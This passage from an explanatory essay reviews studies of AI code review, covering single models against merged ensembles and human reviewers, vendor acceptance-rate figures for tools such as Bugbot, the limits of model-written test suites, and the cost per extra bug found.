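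Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, compared five models on 150 code samples, most with planted faults. Each model found about 70% of the security faults. Four found none of the performance faults, such as a database query with no limit on the number of results. In 19 samples, no model found anything.

Kumar and colleagues also conclude that combining models makes reviews worse, but their evidence for this is unreliable. They report that Claude Haiku 4.5 alone found 29.3% of the faults, while its union with Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 22.6%. This is impossible, because a union includes every fault that either model found.

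### A second run or a second developer

Merging several AI reviews can improve on a single review. For *SWR-Bench*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 proposed code changes from 12 Python projects, along with the problems human reviewers had raised. Having a model merge several AI reviews into one raised F1 by up to 43.67%, which would raise a score of 20% to about 29%. But this gain doesn't show whether the extra reviews should come from another developer's model.

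*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a fair test of that. It compared one review, several merged reviews by the same model, and merged reviews by three models of similar strength. The test set had 1,000 proposed changes to open-source projects, each introducing a bug that people later confirmed. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the change became part of the project, and developers found the rest afterwards.

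A reviewer succeeded if the bug was among its first five findings, so it couldn't score higher just by listing more findings. Each figure below is an average over the two halves of the test set.

| Arrangement | Bugs found | Findings per review | Price per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, one run | 57.3% | 3.1 | $1.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, one run with a request to be comprehensive | 62.7% | 4.6 | $1.59 |
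| GPT-5.6 Sol, three runs merged | 60.8% | 3.9 | $6.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, five runs merged | 62.0% | 4.1 | $9.77 |
| Three different models merged | 59.8% | 3.4 | $6.24 |
| Claude Opus 5, one run | 71.9% | 6.3 | $2.97 |

Three runs of GPT-5.6 Sol found one percentage point more of the bugs (ten in 1,000) than a mixed team of GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, too small a difference to favour either. Asking a single run for a more comprehensive list worked better than both and cost about a quarter as much. Claude Opus 5 did best, and asking it to be comprehensive made little difference, perhaps because its lists were already long.

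The result counts against mixing, but the three models may still have found different bugs. Their separate reviews would have contained about eight findings in total, while the merged list averaged 3.4. The merging model removed duplicates, and it may also have dropped real bugs that only one reviewer had reported.

In *CodeReviewBench*, Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) built a simple review tool and ran it with three sets of models: all from OpenAI, all from Anthropic, and a mixture of the two. Each version found 48 known issues in the same 50 code changes, but the issues differed between versions. Mixing the two developers' models in one tool therefore did not increase the number of issues found, but combining the findings of all three versions would have.

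Yang and colleagues also found that the reviewer opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs but correctly identified the bug in only 56.2%. Bugs visible in the changed lines were much easier to find than those that required knowledge of other files or of the project. On two large private codebases, where fewer bugs were visible in this way, performance fell by up to 25.5%.

Adding people helped more than adding models. Human reviewers and Claude Opus 5 together found 82.1% of the open-source bugs, about ten percentage points more than Claude found alone. The human contribution depends on the makeup of the test set, half of which was bugs that people had caught before merging, though the split was also nearly equal when the team collected the bugs.

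### What the answer keys leave out

A person eventually found every bug in that test set. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar limit in their benchmark, which follows commercial review tools on public projects. When a tool comments on a change, a model checks whether the developer then fixed the problem. The benchmark counts the problems fixed after a tool's review, and the tool's detection rate is the share of those it had pointed out. CodeRabbit had the highest rate, at 49.9%. An omission that neither the tool nor the developer noticed doesn't count as a miss.

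Experts can write more thorough answer keys, but these are incomplete too. Zhang and colleagues' key lists 136 issues in 50 code changes. Six of those issues were missed by every one of the 20 tools they tracked. The key also omits 41 concerns, each raised independently by at least three tools. Every time people reviewed the 50 changes again, they found real issues that the previous pass had missed.

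Tools score much lower against a more thorough answer key. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) reports results on AACR-Bench, whose key combines human reviewers' comments with AI suggestions that people have checked. Across several tools and models, the share of issues found ranged from 5% to 29%. The settings that found 23% or more had a precision of 7% to 8%, so a developer would read 12 to 14 comments for each one that matched the key.

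### What the makers of review tools report

Anthropic introduced a review service for its coding assistant in March 2026. According to Anthropic, several agents examine a change in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem. A verification step then tries to remove false alarms. Because this ensemble divides the work by class of problem, it might miss an omission that falls outside every agent's assigned class.

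The available results are Anthropic's own. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of the company's code changes receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. The service found issues in 84% of changes over 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, and in 31% of changes under 50 lines, with an average of 0.5. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. A review takes about 20 minutes and generally costs $15 to $25, five to eight times the price of a Claude Opus 5 review in Yang and colleagues' test.

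Engineers can ignore a bad comment without marking it, so the true share of incorrect findings may be higher than 1%. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a reviewer called Bugbot, uses a stricter measure, the share of reported bugs that developers resolve before merging the change. Writing for Cursor, Zhao reports in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* that Bugbot's share rose from 52% in July 2025 to 78.13%, based on 50,310 public code changes. In the same comparison, Greptile scored 63.49% and GitHub Copilot 46.69%.

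Zhao treats the unresolved findings as false positives, but developers also skip valid comments for lack of time. The ranking also depends on who measures it. Zhang and colleagues, one of whom works for Greptile, used a similar measure and put Greptile at 72.6% and Cursor at 68.6%. GitHub tested Rubber Duck, its second-model reviewer, by checking whether the finished code worked, so those results can't be compared with acceptance rates.

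Acceptance rates don't measure what a reviewer missed. A tool that reported only a few obvious bugs could have a perfect acceptance rate. The rate can also rise because a tool has stopped reporting low-confidence omissions.

An early design of Bugbot shows how that might happen. According to Cursor's description, quoted by a user in *Bug bot efficiency* on the company's forum, Bugbot ran eight passes over a change, shuffled the order of the changed code each time, and dropped any bug that appeared in only one pass. If the passes are independent, a wrong comparison that each pass detects 60% of the time survives this filter 99% of the time. A missing permission check that each pass detects 10% of the time turns up in at least one pass 57% of the time, but survives the filter only 19% of the time.

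Bugbot's users have complained that it reports some bugs only in later rounds of review. In *Bugbot doesn't catch all issues on first pass*, one user describes three rounds that each raised different bugs, all present in the original code. Jacob_Steele needed five or six rounds in *BugBot Not Finding All Bugs First Pass*, and someone replied that this was a known issue. These are anecdotes, but they fit Dong's finding that further readings keep turning up new faults.

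### Tests written by models

A test suite works like the checklist in enumerate-then-check. Each test pairs an input with the expected result, and a computer checks whether the program produces it. If models could write good suites, developers could find many omissions by running the code instead of requesting another review.

Chen and colleagues argue that models judge items better than they list them. They tested this on 164 short Python problems, for which they collected 1,560 correct programs and 904 wrong ones. Qwen2.5 models wrote a test suite for each problem from its description alone, and the team ran the programs against the suites. The same models also judged the programs one at a time.

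| Model size (parameters) | F1 when judging programs | Correct programs the suites accepted | Wrong programs the suites rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0.76 | 33% | 94% |
| 7 billion | 0.85 | 19% | 98% |
| 14 billion | 0.74 | 29% | 97% |
| 72 billion | 0.90 | 42% | 97% |

The models judged code fairly well but wrote test suites that rejected most correct programs. The last column makes these suites look better than they are, because a suite that rejects nearly everything will also reject most wrong programs. Better instructions helped somewhat, but even with the best of four prompts, the 14-billion-parameter model's suites accepted only 51% of correct programs.

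Chen and colleagues attribute the rejections to invented requirements. In a separate audit of 164 suites, though, the most common problem was a miscalculated result. In 70% of the suites, the tests ran properly but expected the wrong output from a correct program. For example, a suite for the account function might expect it to keep an account that has been inactive for exactly 365 days. Such a test would mistakenly impose a requirement that the description never stated.

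A wrong expected result in a test is an error of commission, and it is exposed when a correct program fails the test. The team therefore discarded every suite that rejected a program known to be correct. Across seven models, the rate at which suites rejected other correct programs fell from 58% or more to about 5% or less. But only 5% to 39% of the suites remained, depending on the model. A quarter of the remaining suites from the weakest model, Mistral 7B, accepted every program, which makes them useless as tests.

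Many more suites became usable when the researchers replaced each wrong expected result with the output of the known correct program. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, this raised the share of usable suites from 20.7% to 69.0%. The gain was larger for weaker models, reaching more than tenfold for Mistral. The suites that still failed contained requirements the model had invented, such as an error message for inputs that the description never mentioned.

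After repair, the Qwen suites still rejected 94.6% of wrong programs. The model had therefore chosen useful inputs, and its main problem was working out the results rather than omitting test cases. This is more encouraging than the word-list experiments. However, a suite needs only one suitable test to reject a wrong program, so it could score well and still leave several cases untested.

On a sample of 80 problems, Claude Opus 4.8's test suites accepted 49.0% of correct programs without reasoning and 78.7% with it. For GPT-5.1, the share fell from 38.7% to 31.6% with reasoning, though Chen and colleagues conclude only that reasoning didn't help that model.

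Both remedies need a program known to be correct, which a developer writing something new doesn't have. The repaired suites also rejected 7.5% to 16.1% of correct programs written by models from other families, depending on which model had written the tests. A reference program can also pass its own omissions on to the tests. If it lacks a permission check on deletions, a test that correctly expects the program to refuse an unauthorised user's deletion will look wrong, and the repair will change the test to expect the deletion to succeed. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) adds that model-written tests tend to target the mistakes models make and neglect those people make.

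### The price of one more bug

The prices in Yang and colleagues' test make it possible to apply the break-even rule to real reviews. Suppose a team already runs GPT-5.6 Sol once on every change, and one change in five has a bug. The study didn't measure false alarms, so the calculation instead charges for the time spent reading each additional finding: two minutes of a developer's time at $60 an hour, or $2. Then

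cost per extra bug = (added price + $2 × added findings) / (0.2 × added detection).

| Change from one run of GPT-5.6 Sol | Model fees per extra bug | Fees and reading time per extra bug |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a comprehensive list | none (fees fall) | $260 |
| Switch to Claude Opus 5 | $40 | $260 |
| Merge three runs | $650 | $850 |
| Merge three different models | $900 | $980 |
| Merge five runs | $850 | $1,060 |

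Changing the instructions or the model costs far less per extra bug than any of the ensembles. For Claude Opus 5, reading time accounts for more than four fifths of the cost. The exact amounts depend on the assumptions, and the ensembles' figures are especially uncertain because the differences in detection between them are small. Still, an ensemble would need to find many more bugs than these did to compete. The cheaper options are worth trying first, even when catching a bug could be worth $1,000, as with a missing permission check in a payment system.

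### How code differs from medicine

Outside checks are easier to run in code review than in medicine. Rerunning a test suite takes little effort, and a simple program can sometimes find what a model overlooks. Dong planted faults such as mixed units and duplicated rows in 140 scientific data sets. A program written from the data's documentation caught 92 of them, and GPT-5.6 Terra caught 65. Together they caught 112, with false alarms on 2.9% of clean data sets, all from the model. Most of these faults were errors of commission rather than omission, but the result suggests that an AI reviewer may be best paired with an ordinary program. A clinic can use a program to check for conflicts with a recorded allergy, but not to check for most of what belongs in a treatment plan.

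Mistakes in code are also easier to undo. About half of the bugs that Yang and colleagues collected had escaped human review, and developers fixed them later. But adding a missing permission check after a breach doesn't recover stolen data. Still, many teams can reasonably accept a review that misses a minor bug, whereas a patient who doesn't get a necessary test may suffer lasting harm.

An AI review costs four cents at Penda's clinics and can cost several dollars for code, but in both fields people's time can cost more than the model. Programmers have another advantage, because they learn some of what their reviewers missed from later bug fixes, while a clinic may never learn what a test it didn't order would have found.
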